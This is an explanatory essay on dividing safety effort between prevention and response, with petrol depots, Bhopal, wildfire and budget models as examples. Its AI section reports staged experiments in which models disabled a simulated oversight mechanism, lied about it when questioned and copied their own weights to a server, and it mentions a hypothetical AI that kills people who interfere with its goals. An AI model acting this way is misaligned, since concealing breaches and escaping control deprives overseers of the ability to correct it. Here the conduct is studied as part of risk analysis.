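# Prevention and Response in Managing Catastrophic Technological Risks

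## What prevention and response mean

The two main ways to manage a danger are prevention, which makes an accident less likely to start, and response, which limits the harm once one has started. Chemical plant operators, nuclear reactor operators, wildfire agencies and public health services all divide money, staff and attention between the two. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must do the same. Fields use different terms for prevention and response, and a measure that one field calls prevention may count as response in another.

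### A petrol tank as a bow-tie

Safety engineers often sort their measures with a bow-tie diagram, which has causes on the left, an accident at the knot and consequences on the right. *Visualising Risk Reduction* (Chambers, McCulloch and Li, 2024) includes one for a petrol tank that overflows. The case is fictitious but based largely on past accidents. The tank is 60 metres across and 6 metres high, and petrol arrives through another company's pipeline at 300 cubic metres an hour. The level rises about 11 centimetres an hour, so the staff may have a long time to notice a mistake. Once the petrol reaches the rim, 5 cubic metres spill over the side every minute until somebody stops the flow.

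The left of the diagram shows four threats. The delivery may be too large for the space in the tank, somebody may send the petrol to the wrong tank, the tank's isolation valve may fail, or the flow may not stop when it should. The preventive barriers are drawn between these threats and the overflow. Staff calculate the free space before a delivery. An automatic gauge sounds an alarm when the level gets high, and an operator reacts. If that fails, a separate high-level trip closes the tank off. Chambers and colleagues estimate that the four threats would cause nearly three overflows a year without barriers, and less than one a century with them.

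The right-hand side begins with petrol on the ground. A bund, a wall around the tank, holds the spilled liquid, and further containment keeps it on the site if the bund leaks. Distance protects people, a firefighting system tackles flames, and medical and clean-up teams deal with the remaining harm. The severity also depends on circumstances that are not barriers, such as whether the air is calm and when the vapour ignites. If it ignites immediately, the fire might kill two people. If ignition is delayed, a large vapour cloud can explode and kill as many as fifty, since railway tracks, roads and industrial units surround the site. If it doesn't ignite, petrol may still seep into groundwater or a river.

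The diagram fixes the meaning of several words:

- A **hazard** is something able to cause harm, here the stored petrol. It is present on every ordinary day.
- The **top event** is the moment the hazard gets loose, here the overflow.
- A **barrier** is one device, rule or action that can stop the accident sequence, on either side of the top event.

Barriers decay. The level sensor on the tank, for example, wears out or drifts from its calibration, and somebody has to inspect and recalibrate it. For this reason engineers use several barriers, so that no single failure leads to disaster, an approach called defence in depth. Additional barriers protect less if one cause can disable several of them at once, which is called common-cause failure. The fictitious case has this weakness because all its alerts and alarms depend on one gauge.

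Something close to this happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005. According to an accident diagram from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge float stuck so often that staff timed the filling of tanks with alarm clocks. The stuck gauge also disabled the alarms that relied on its signal. The separate high-level switch was in the wrong position because site staff did not understand how it worked. The tank overflowed, and a driver who smelled petrol pressed the fire alarm. The two barriers failed for what look like different mechanical reasons, but both failures stemmed from a poor understanding of the safety equipment.

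Resilience, the ability to survive and recover when the response has failed, lies beyond the right-hand edge of the diagram. For a fuel depot, it might mean that other depots can supply the region and that hospitals have room for the injured. Researchers who study human extinction use a similar sequence on a much larger scale. For example, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe prevention, response and resilience as three layers of defence.

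### Where the line falls

Whether a measure counts as prevention or response depends on when it acts, not when it is put in place. Builders put up the bund around a petrol tank years before any spill, but it belongs to response because it does nothing until petrol has left the tank. Fire pumps, evacuation plans and stocks of medicine are also response measures, even though they are prepared before an accident.

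Disaster planners call this advance work preparedness. It covers the plans, training and stockpiles on which a later response depends. In an introduction to the field, Nathaniel Cooke describes a cycle of four phases: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. Cooke notes that the phases overlap in practice, especially mitigation and preparedness.

The line between prevention and response also depends on which top event the analyst chooses for the bow-tie. If the top event is "petrol reaches the river" instead of "petrol leaves the tank", the same bund becomes a preventive barrier. If it is "the level passes the high mark", the trip that closes the inlet becomes part of the response.

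A vaccine can also be prevention or response, depending on the event to be avoided. For one person that event is an infection, and a vaccine given beforehand is prevention. For a health agency facing a new animal virus, the top event may be spillover, the passing of a pathogen from an animal to a human. If the agency vaccinates the contacts of the first patients, it is responding to an outbreak, even though each dose still works by preventing an infection. Anyone who says that a country spends too little on prevention therefore has to specify which event the spending is supposed to prevent, because people who agree on every figure in the budget can still disagree about the ratio of prevention to response if they have different events in mind.

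Chambers and colleagues define the top event as the first moment when people lose control over the hazard, which is a reasonable convention. The top event is then a leak or overflow for a tank, ignition for a wildfire, and the first human infection for an epidemic. This leaves room on the right-hand side of the diagram for both quick local action and slow, large-scale efforts.

Some measures contribute to both prevention and response, wherever the line between them is drawn. A company that stores less petrol has less that can spill or burn. Clearing dry vegetation can make fires harder to start and slow those that do start. An accountant has to record spending on such measures as either prevention or response, even though its benefit can't be neatly divided between the two.

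### The words each field uses

The table sets the main terms side by side. The match is rough, because each field developed its vocabulary for its own purposes.

| Field | Event in the middle | Before the event | Soon after it | Later, or if early action fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A person develops a disease | Primary prevention, such as vaccination | Secondary prevention: early detection and treatment | Tertiary prevention: limiting the damage of established disease |
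| Wildfire | Ignition | Fire prevention; fuel reduction, which also slows later fires | Initial attack | Extended attack |
| Chemical industry | A leak or overflow | Prevention | Mitigation | Emergency planning, put into action |
| Nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | Prevention of core damage | Containment of radioactive material | Emergency planning, put into action |
| Disaster management | A disaster | Mitigation and preparedness | Response | Recovery |

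Medicine uses the word "prevention" for all three stages. A screening programme that finds small tumours is called secondary prevention, but in bow-tie terms it is an early response because the disease has already begun.

"Mitigation" is more ambiguous. In a bow-tie diagram, mitigation barriers act after the top event. In Cooke's disaster cycle, mitigation comes before the disaster and can mean preventing it. For wildfires, the Arizona Emergency Information Network defines mitigation as action before, during or after an incident that reduces risk to people or property, which covers the whole bow-tie.

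The term "fuel reduction" also covers both prevention and response. The *Glossary of Wildland Fire Terminology Summary of Changes* (2008), a US document, lists the reduction of fuel hazards under fire prevention, along with public education and law enforcement. A vocabulary list from the State of Oregon defines "hazard reduction" more broadly, as treatment that reduces both the threat of ignition and a fire's intensity or rate of spread. The broader definition fits the bow-tie better because a thinned forest can still catch fire.

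Initial attack is the first effort to put out a wildfire, usually within hours of its discovery. *Initial Attack*, from Canada's interagency fire centre (CIFFC), defines it in terms of the first firefighting forces to arrive. American definitions vary more in the kind of response they include. *Wildland Fire Management Terminology*, from the US National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC), defines it as an aggressive suppression action, while the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework* (2024) includes anything from monitoring a fire to aggressive suppression. A success rate for initial attack is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of fire the agency counted.

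Extended attack begins when the first effort has not met its objective, generally within 24 hours, or when the fire grows more complex. In its glossary entry on *initial response resource quantity*, the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) adds that local resources are no longer enough and that the fire has outgrown the initial commander's abilities. Fire crews have contained a fire when they expect it to spread no further, and have controlled it when they have also reduced its burning until it no longer threatens to spread or do damage.

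This vocabulary is still changing, partly for political reasons. In a May 2026 memo, NWCG (2026) dropped the terms "managed fire" and "less than full suppression" for fires under federal jurisdiction. One stated aim was to strengthen public trust. The new wording describes every wildfire response as an active effort to control the fire, but still allows strategies to change with conditions.

### The bow-tie for AI

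An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of software. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of having programmers write it line by line. During this training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The weights matter for safety because anyone with a copy can run the model.

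An AI agent pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, and may create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. Developers often test or run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, for example by blocking internet access.

Alignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities as people intend. Alignment training tries to produce that tendency, but success in training does not guarantee it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, going to that location had always meant getting the coin, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's behaviour which of the two it had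 learned to do.

For AI, the hazard is a capable system instead of petrol. The top event occurs when the system acts outside the limits its developer set, for instance by leaving its sandbox or using a password it has no permission to use. Alignment training, testing, sandboxes and narrow permissions are on the left. Monitoring, shutdown, the withdrawal of access and, in a bad case, a search for copies on other people's computers are on the right. AI developers also use defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) says that they combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment.

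Loss of control lies far to the right on the bow-tie. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from ordinary cases in which a system does something its developer or user did not want. They also exclude passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes. A bow-tie describes that process poorly because it may have no identifiable moment of breach.

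If the top event at the center of the diagram is the first breach of a limit, much of the response falls between that breach and loss of control. For example, an agent that leaves its sandbox on a company's own servers has caused a top event, but if staff notice and stop it within minutes, nobody has lost control in the larger sense. If the top event were loss of control itself, every shutdown of a misbehaving system would count as prevention, and response would begin only when, by definition, very little could still work.

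Laboratory experiments have produced small versions of such breaches. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when questioned. In at least one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. These situations were staged and pushed the models strongly towards misconduct, so they do not show how often a system would act this way in ordinary use. They do show that an AI system, unlike a petrol tank, may conceal the top event from the people who would have to respond to it.

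Bengio and colleagues argue that a breach can grow into loss of control only if the AI system has abilities that can undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

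Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and some consider even human extinction plausible. Among those who do not, some expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, which means the hazard would stay small. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, so they are relying on barriers to the right of the top event.

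## Dividing a budget between prevention and response

An organisation with a fixed safety budget has to decide how to divide it between prevention and response. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple way to think about the choice. The paper is about extinction risks, but the same arithmetic works for an accident that could destroy a town.

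### Multiplying the layers

They divide the path to extinction into three steps and give each one a probability:

- **c** is the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- **g** is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global because the response fails.
- **e** is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction because humanity's resilience fails.

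Both g and e assume that the previous step has already happened, so the overall probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.2, so p is 0.01. Lowering c by 0.05 halves both c and p, while lowering g by 0.05 reduces g and p by only a tenth. Halving g would reduce p as much as halving c, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to compare relative reductions by asking how many times they could halve each probability with the money available.

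Budget decisions can easily go wrong when two departments report their results in percentage points. If a response team cuts its failure rate from 50 to 45 per cent and a prevention programme cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent, both have gained five points, but the prevention programme has reduced the overall risk five times as much.

The multiplication is always valid, but its inputs may be wrong. A planner who estimates g from drills, when the radios work and the staff are at their posts, will be too optimistic if the cause of the accident also disables the response (a common-cause failure). One measure can also affect several layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation but give the example of pandemic traffic restrictions, which slow the spread of the disease but might also slow research on a treatment.

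### Whether a response can work

A response is useful only if people can still limit the damage when they first notice it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks into three classes by how the damage grows.

A **large** risk is already global by the time anyone can react. Their main example is a big asteroid. After impact, g is close to 1 and there may be little anyone can do to lower it. They would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food production, which lowers e.

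A **leverage** risk grows enormously in one or a few steps. Such steps are most common in systems designed to concentrate power or control. For instance, a few people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war. Responders have few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would prevent most of the damage. Response spending can therefore be worthwhile if planners identify that step in advance and target it.

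A **cascading** risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. This gives people the most opportunities to respond, and acting early helps a great deal. If cases double every four days, a response that starts twelve days late faces eight times as many cases. The advantage shrinks if the hazard is hard to recognise, makes cooperation difficult, or spreads faster than people can act. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, permanent response teams with plans they can carry out quickly, and a check that the disaster itself won't disable the plan, as a power cut could if the only instructions were on a computer.

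A risk's class can change as technology improves, because "too fast" depends on how quickly people can respond. Some risks are also hard to classify. One of the article's five examples is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a leverage risk if a single improvement in the algorithm triggers it, but say it could also be a rapid cascade. A rapid cascade would leave at least some room for automatic cut-offs.

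### A worked example

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover every layer of defence, because spending on each one has diminishing returns. For example, a plant's first safety inspector finds the obvious faults, leaving very few for the tenth to find. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not specify how quickly returns fall.

Suppose spending x on prevention divides c by (1 + x)², and spending y on response divides g by (1 + y). The budget is 10 units, so x + y = 10, and resilience does not change. The planner wants to maximize (1 + x)² × (1 + y), the factor by which this spending divides the risk.

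At the best split, the last unit of money reduces the risk by the same proportion whether it goes to prevention or response. Extra prevention reduces c at a proportional rate of 2/(1 + x), and extra response reduces g at a rate of 1/(1 + y). These rates are equal when 1 + x is twice 1 + y, which gives x = 7 and y = 3 for a budget of 10. This spending divides the risk by 8² × 4 = 256. The table shows the results for several budgets.

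| Budget | Best split (prevention, response) | Best split divides risk by | Prevention alone | Response alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 32 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 7, 3 | 256 | 121 | 11 |
| 22 | 15, 7 | 2,048 | 529 | 23 |

A budget of 1 or less should all go to prevention, because the first unit reduces the risk faster there. Response should receive money only once the returns from prevention have fallen to the level of those from response. With a budget of 10, an even split would divide the risk by 216, which is not much worse than the optimum, so a planner who is unsure of the exact curves loses little by funding both. The starting values of c and g do not affect the split, since only relative reductions matter.

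If response can't work at all, as with the asteroid, spending on it doesn't change g. All 10 units should then go to prevention, which divides the risk by 121. But if money improves resilience at the rate assumed for response, the planner can spend 7 units on prevention and 3 on resilience, which again divides the risk by 256.

A response may also need a minimum amount of money before it achieves anything. If the first 2 units of response spending have no effect, the best split is about 5.7 units for prevention and 4.3 for response, which divides the risk by 148, so response is still worth funding. If the first 4 units have no effect, the best budget that includes a working response divides the risk by only 76, and the planner should spend everything on prevention. A small organisation in this position might do better to share a response service with others.

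### Counting smaller disasters

The formula counts only extinction, but people also want to avoid catastrophes that kill thousands or millions. Prevention stops disasters of every size, while response helps only after a catastrophe has begun and resilience only after it has become global. A common objection to the formula is that the earlier layers should therefore get a larger share of the money than it suggests.

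How much larger depends on how bad extinction is compared with the other outcomes. If a contained catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a global catastrophe that humanity survives as 10, and extinction as 100, the probabilities from the first example give an expected loss of 1.45. Halving c reduces it by 0.725, halving g by 0.675 and halving e by 0.45, so prevention is slightly better than response and much better than resilience. If extinction counts as a million instead, the three are almost exactly equal again. Planners who agree on every probability may therefore want different budgets because they disagree about how bad extinction is.

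One argument for response is that a hospital or fire crew can deal with many kinds of disaster, whereas a system for deflecting asteroids prevents only one. Analysing one hazard at a time, as the formula does, leaves out this benefit and so undervalues general response services.

### Ordinary losses and forest fires

Economists have studied the same choice for losses that can be measured in money. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished between self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. For the petrol tank, the high-level trip is self-protection and the bund is self-insurance. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so halving either one halves the expected loss.

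Two measures that reduce the expected loss equally can leave a firm with different amounts of money after an accident. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost it $50 million. For $2 million it can either lower the chance to 6 per cent or lower the cost to $30 million. Either measure reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $3 million, which just covers the $2 million spent. If the accident happens, the firm has $48 million left if it chose prevention, $68 million if it chose response, and $50 million if it did nothing. A firm that needs at least $60 million to stay in business should therefore choose response.

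This argument doesn't apply to extinction, because there is no smaller version of it. All three layers in the formula change only the probability.

Ehrlich and Becker also showed that insurance affects the two measures differently. A firm with good insurance has less reason to limit the damage from an accident, because the insurer will pay for it. But the firm may have more reason to prevent accidents if the insurer charges careful customers less. Government disaster relief is like insurance whose price doesn't depend on how careful anyone is, so it can weaken both incentives.

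These calculations help to divide a budget but not to decide how large it should be. Foresters use the cost-plus-loss model for that. In 1925, William Sparhawk of the US Forest Service proposed that agencies minimise the sum of what they spend on protection before fires start, what they spend on fighting fires, and the damage the fires do.

For example, suppose a district spends w million dollars a year on prevention, and firefighting and damage then cost 36/(1 + w) million. Without prevention, the total is $36 million. Spending $5 million on prevention reduces the other costs to $6 million, for a total of $11 million, the lowest possible. Spending $11 million on prevention reduces the other costs to $3 million, but the total rises to $14 million. At the optimum, some fires still occur, and the last dollar spent on prevention saves one dollar in firefighting and damage.

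In the simplest version of the model, the number of fires determines firefighting costs. In practice an agency also chooses how hard to fight each fire, so it has to work out the best levels of prevention and firefighting spending together. It also has to put a price on everything a fire can destroy, which is easier for timber than for human lives.

### Why governments favour relief

Elected politicians decide many of these budgets, so it matters what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied this using election results, natural disaster damage and federal spending for about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They measured federal spending per person on relief and on preparedness in each county over the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled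 for national swings, the damage the county had suffered and how it had voted before.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote.

Healy and Malhotra tested several possible explanations. Spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over all three years, so voters weren't simply responding to whatever happened just before the election. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. The recipient did matter, because relief paid directly to individuals won votes and collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness money pays for collective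 projects such as flood defences, which may be part of why voters ignore it. A relief payment is also easier to notice than a flood that was prevented.

Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, even including new fire department grants mostly intended to address terrorism.

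To find out whether this was a mistake, Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending with later damage. They estimated that an extra dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and the depreciation of what the money had built. Their standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle, but even $1.60 would more than repay the dollar. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project may prevent less damage if the government has already done the most urgent ones.

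Healy and Malhotra's categories don't correspond to the two sides of the bow-tie. Preparedness includes flood defences, which limit damage, and training for firefighters. Relief is mostly compensation, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. When they looked separately at preparedness meant to improve emergency response, they found no clear effect on damage. But they counted only damage to property and crops, and well-trained crews may mainly save lives. The study is good evidence that the United States spent too little before disasters, but much weaker evidence on how to divide that money between prevention and response.

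Voters do sometimes support preparedness after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, although the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

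Katrina was also an exception to the rule that relief wins votes. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early news coverage of a badly managed rescue outweighed the money that came later. If so, voters may judge the quality of an emergency response separately from the size of the payments.

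Governments may be able to make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local projects. The president's party gained 1.9 percentage points more in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

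*Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (Route Fifty, 2021) describes a later study in which researchers found that voters opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If the researchers are right, publishing the returns on preparedness might change budgets more than another flood would.

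### How much to spend on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a version of the cost-plus-loss approach to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what share of national income a society should give up to make extinction less likely. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

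The main version of the model has four important assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Every full year of GDP spent on safety halves the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If society spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ. Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best amount falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if one future generation counts as well. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged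 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or the spending did too little.

The main result is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or roughly $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in single years of consumption but the cost of safety as a share of ten years' income. If both were in the same unit, even the first dollar spent on safety would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

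Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged, spending one year of GDP would reduce the risk by an amount worth $125,000 per person, which is more than it costs. A smaller programme could also be worth its cost if the spending were more effective than Jones assumes. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points to break even. Most of the disagreement about how much to spend comes from the model's effectiveness figures, which are assumed rather than measured.

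The model has only one kind of safety spending, so it can't show how to divide the money between prevention and response. It also describes what would be best for society, but AI companies have different incentives. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company expects the others to race ahead whatever it does, and so races too. One of Jones's suggestions is to tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and use the revenue for safety research.

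When nobody knows how effective a measure will be, it can help to calculate how effective it would need to be to justify its cost. RAND, a US research organisation, took this approach to AI in a report published in October 2025, which examines what would have to be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs.

Suppose a $10 billion programme addresses an AI accident that has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the programme has to reduce it by a fifth to break even. Prevention could do this by lowering the chance from 5 to 4 per cent, or response could do it by lowering the damage to $800 billion. If the accident would cause only $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5 billion, and no programme at this price can break even. Sceptics and enthusiasts can both use this calculation, since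 they only have to judge whether the required improvement is plausible.

Less severe accidents may also matter if there are many of them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) refers to Jackson's earlier work with David Frelinger on plausible AI accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars or more. Jackson expects such accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. The argument builds on Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody can foresee.

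If Perrow's argument holds for AI, prevention can lower c only to a certain limit, and money beyond that point should go to response and resilience. Jackson relies on hypothetical scenarios, so the limit is unknown, but it could change a budget considerably. In the worked example, suppose prevention could not reduce c below a sixteenth of its starting value. It would reach that limit after 3 units, and the other 7 should go to response.

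## Chemical plants and layers of protection

A chemical company can reduce its need for both prevention and response by keeping less hazardous material on site. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz urged engineers to remove hazards where they could, instead of relying on equipment and procedures to control them. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design.

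### Removing the hazard

Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* lists four strategies:

- **Minimise:** use or store less. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, suggests replacing a large reaction vessel with a long, thin tube. In theory, 1,000 tonnes a year could pass through a tube 1 centimetre wide, and the width of the tube would limit the speed of any leak.
- **Substitute:** use a less dangerous material. Waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Any excess carbon dioxide fails to dissolve, so nobody can overdose the water.
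- **Moderate:** use milder conditions. Ammonia that is cold enough to stay liquid at ordinary pressure escapes more slowly through a hole than ammonia kept liquid by high pressure.
- **Simplify:** remove equipment that can fail or confuse people. An operator can see the level in a translucent plastic tank without relying on a gauge.

Safety specialists rank measures in a similar order, known as the hierarchy of controls. Their first choice is to eliminate a hazard or substitute something safer, followed by engineering controls such as guards and ventilation, then rules and training, and finally protective equipment for workers. Measures near the top depend on fewer things going right in an emergency. Kletz gives the example of fire protection. A water spray works only if a person or device turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off,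 or a maintenance crew may forget to put it back. Replacing a flammable material with a non-flammable one removes the hazard that both measures guard against.

Reducing a hazard in one place can increase it in another, since a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries by road. Companies have also been slow to adopt unfamiliar designs. Kletz describes a compact rotating machine called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, because operating managers doubted its reliability and the saving was a small part of a project's total cost.

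### Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, kept a large stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC) that it did not need to store. MIC is a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts with water, giving off heat. The plant, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, made MIC solely to turn it into an insecticide. If the plant had used MIC as soon as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. Combining the same raw materials in a different order would have avoided MIC, but would have cost more.

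On the night of 2 December 1984, about 500 litres of water entered a tank containing 42 tonnes of MIC. Investigators still dispute how it got there. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) notes that the tank could hold 50 tonnes and that staff were supposed to fill it no more than halfway. The reaction heated the tank to as much as 200°C, and the rising pressure opened a safety valve. The ministry also describes the state of the plant's defences:

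| Defence | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C | Off for at least six months |
| Nitrogen pressure | Keep contaminants out | Missing since 21 October |
| Instruments and alarms | Warn of heat or pressure | Defective or disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Already held 1 tonne |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Soda unchecked since 23 October |
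| Flare | Burn gas that passed the scrubber | Dismantled for maintenance |

Some of these failures had a common cause. With the refrigeration off, the tank was warm enough to set off its temperature alarm constantly, so staff disconnected the alarm. A cost-cutting programme in 1983 had also reduced staff, maintenance and inspections across the plant.

Better maintenance would not have been enough to contain the gas. The scrubber held enough soda to neutralise 3.5 tonnes of MIC, but about 40 tonnes escaped. The French ministry doubts that the flare could have burned the rest fast enough. The designers had not considered a runaway reaction caused by water in the tank, so they sized the safeguards on the right-hand side of the bow-tie for a much smaller accident.

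The neighbours had almost no protection. The alarm inside the plant sounded at about 12:30 am, but the public siren did not sound until about 2:30, when the release was ending. Neither the company nor the local authorities had adopted an evacuation plan. The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes residents running out of their homes directly into the gas. According to the French ministry, many of them might have been saved by holding a wet cloth over the nose and mouth, or by fleeing across the wind instead of with it. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) adds that the city had no emergency system for mass casualties, and that its doctors did not know exactly which gas was involved. The official death toll is 3,787, but other estimates reach 25,000.

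The disaster led to changes on both sides of the bow-tie. Many companies cut their stocks of dangerous intermediate chemicals within a year, and in 1985 a DuPont plant in Texas began making MIC without storing it. The National Research Council also describes two changes in US law. A 1986 act created local emergency planning committees and required companies to report their chemical stocks to local officials. A 1992 standard required companies to analyse hazards, maintain equipment and review changes to a plant before making them.

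### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a plant has enough barriers. AIChE traces its spread to a 1997 conference and a book published in 2001. As AIChE's *LOPA* explains, analysts consider one cause and one consequence at a time and use only order-of-magnitude estimates. A typical analysis has six steps:

1. **Choose a scenario.** Suppose the cooling pump on a reactor stops, the contents overheat and the vessel bursts.
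2. **Estimate how often the cause occurs.** The pump fails once in ten years.
3. **List the barriers that count.** Each must be able to stop the accident by itself, and must not depend on the pump or on another barrier. Here they are the ordinary control system, an operator responding to a separate alarm, and an automatic shutdown.
4. **Estimate how often each barrier fails when needed.** The figures are 1 in 10 for the control system, 1 in 10 for the operator and 1 in 100 for the shutdown.
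5. **Multiply.** The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one accident in 100,000 years.
6. **Compare the result with a target.** If the company tolerates one such accident in a million years, it must reduce the rate by another factor of ten. It could add a barrier that fails 1 time in 10, improve an existing one, or change the process so that the vessel can't burst.

An accident expected once in 100,000 years at one plant can be frequent across a region, which may have thousands of plants with many such scenarios each. If 11,000 plants each had ten scenarios at this rate, there would be about one accident a year. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the three barriers fails three times as often as the analyst assumed, the accident becomes 27 times as likely, or about once in 3,700 years.

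Analysts don't normally count evacuation or the public fire service as barriers in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), because their success depends on too many circumstances. A company that spends money only where LOPA shows a benefit may therefore neglect both. At Bhopal, people living near the plant needed these measures once the gas had escaped.

### Barriers that fail together

Step 5 is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 will then fail together 1 time in 10,000. A simple way to allow for common-cause failure is the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of a barrier's failures that have a common cause. If each barrier fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately

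βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers causes that disable both barriers, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both barriers fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. If the fault they guard against occurs once every ten years, the plant would expect an accident about every 9,000 years, instead of every 100,000 years if the barriers failed independently.

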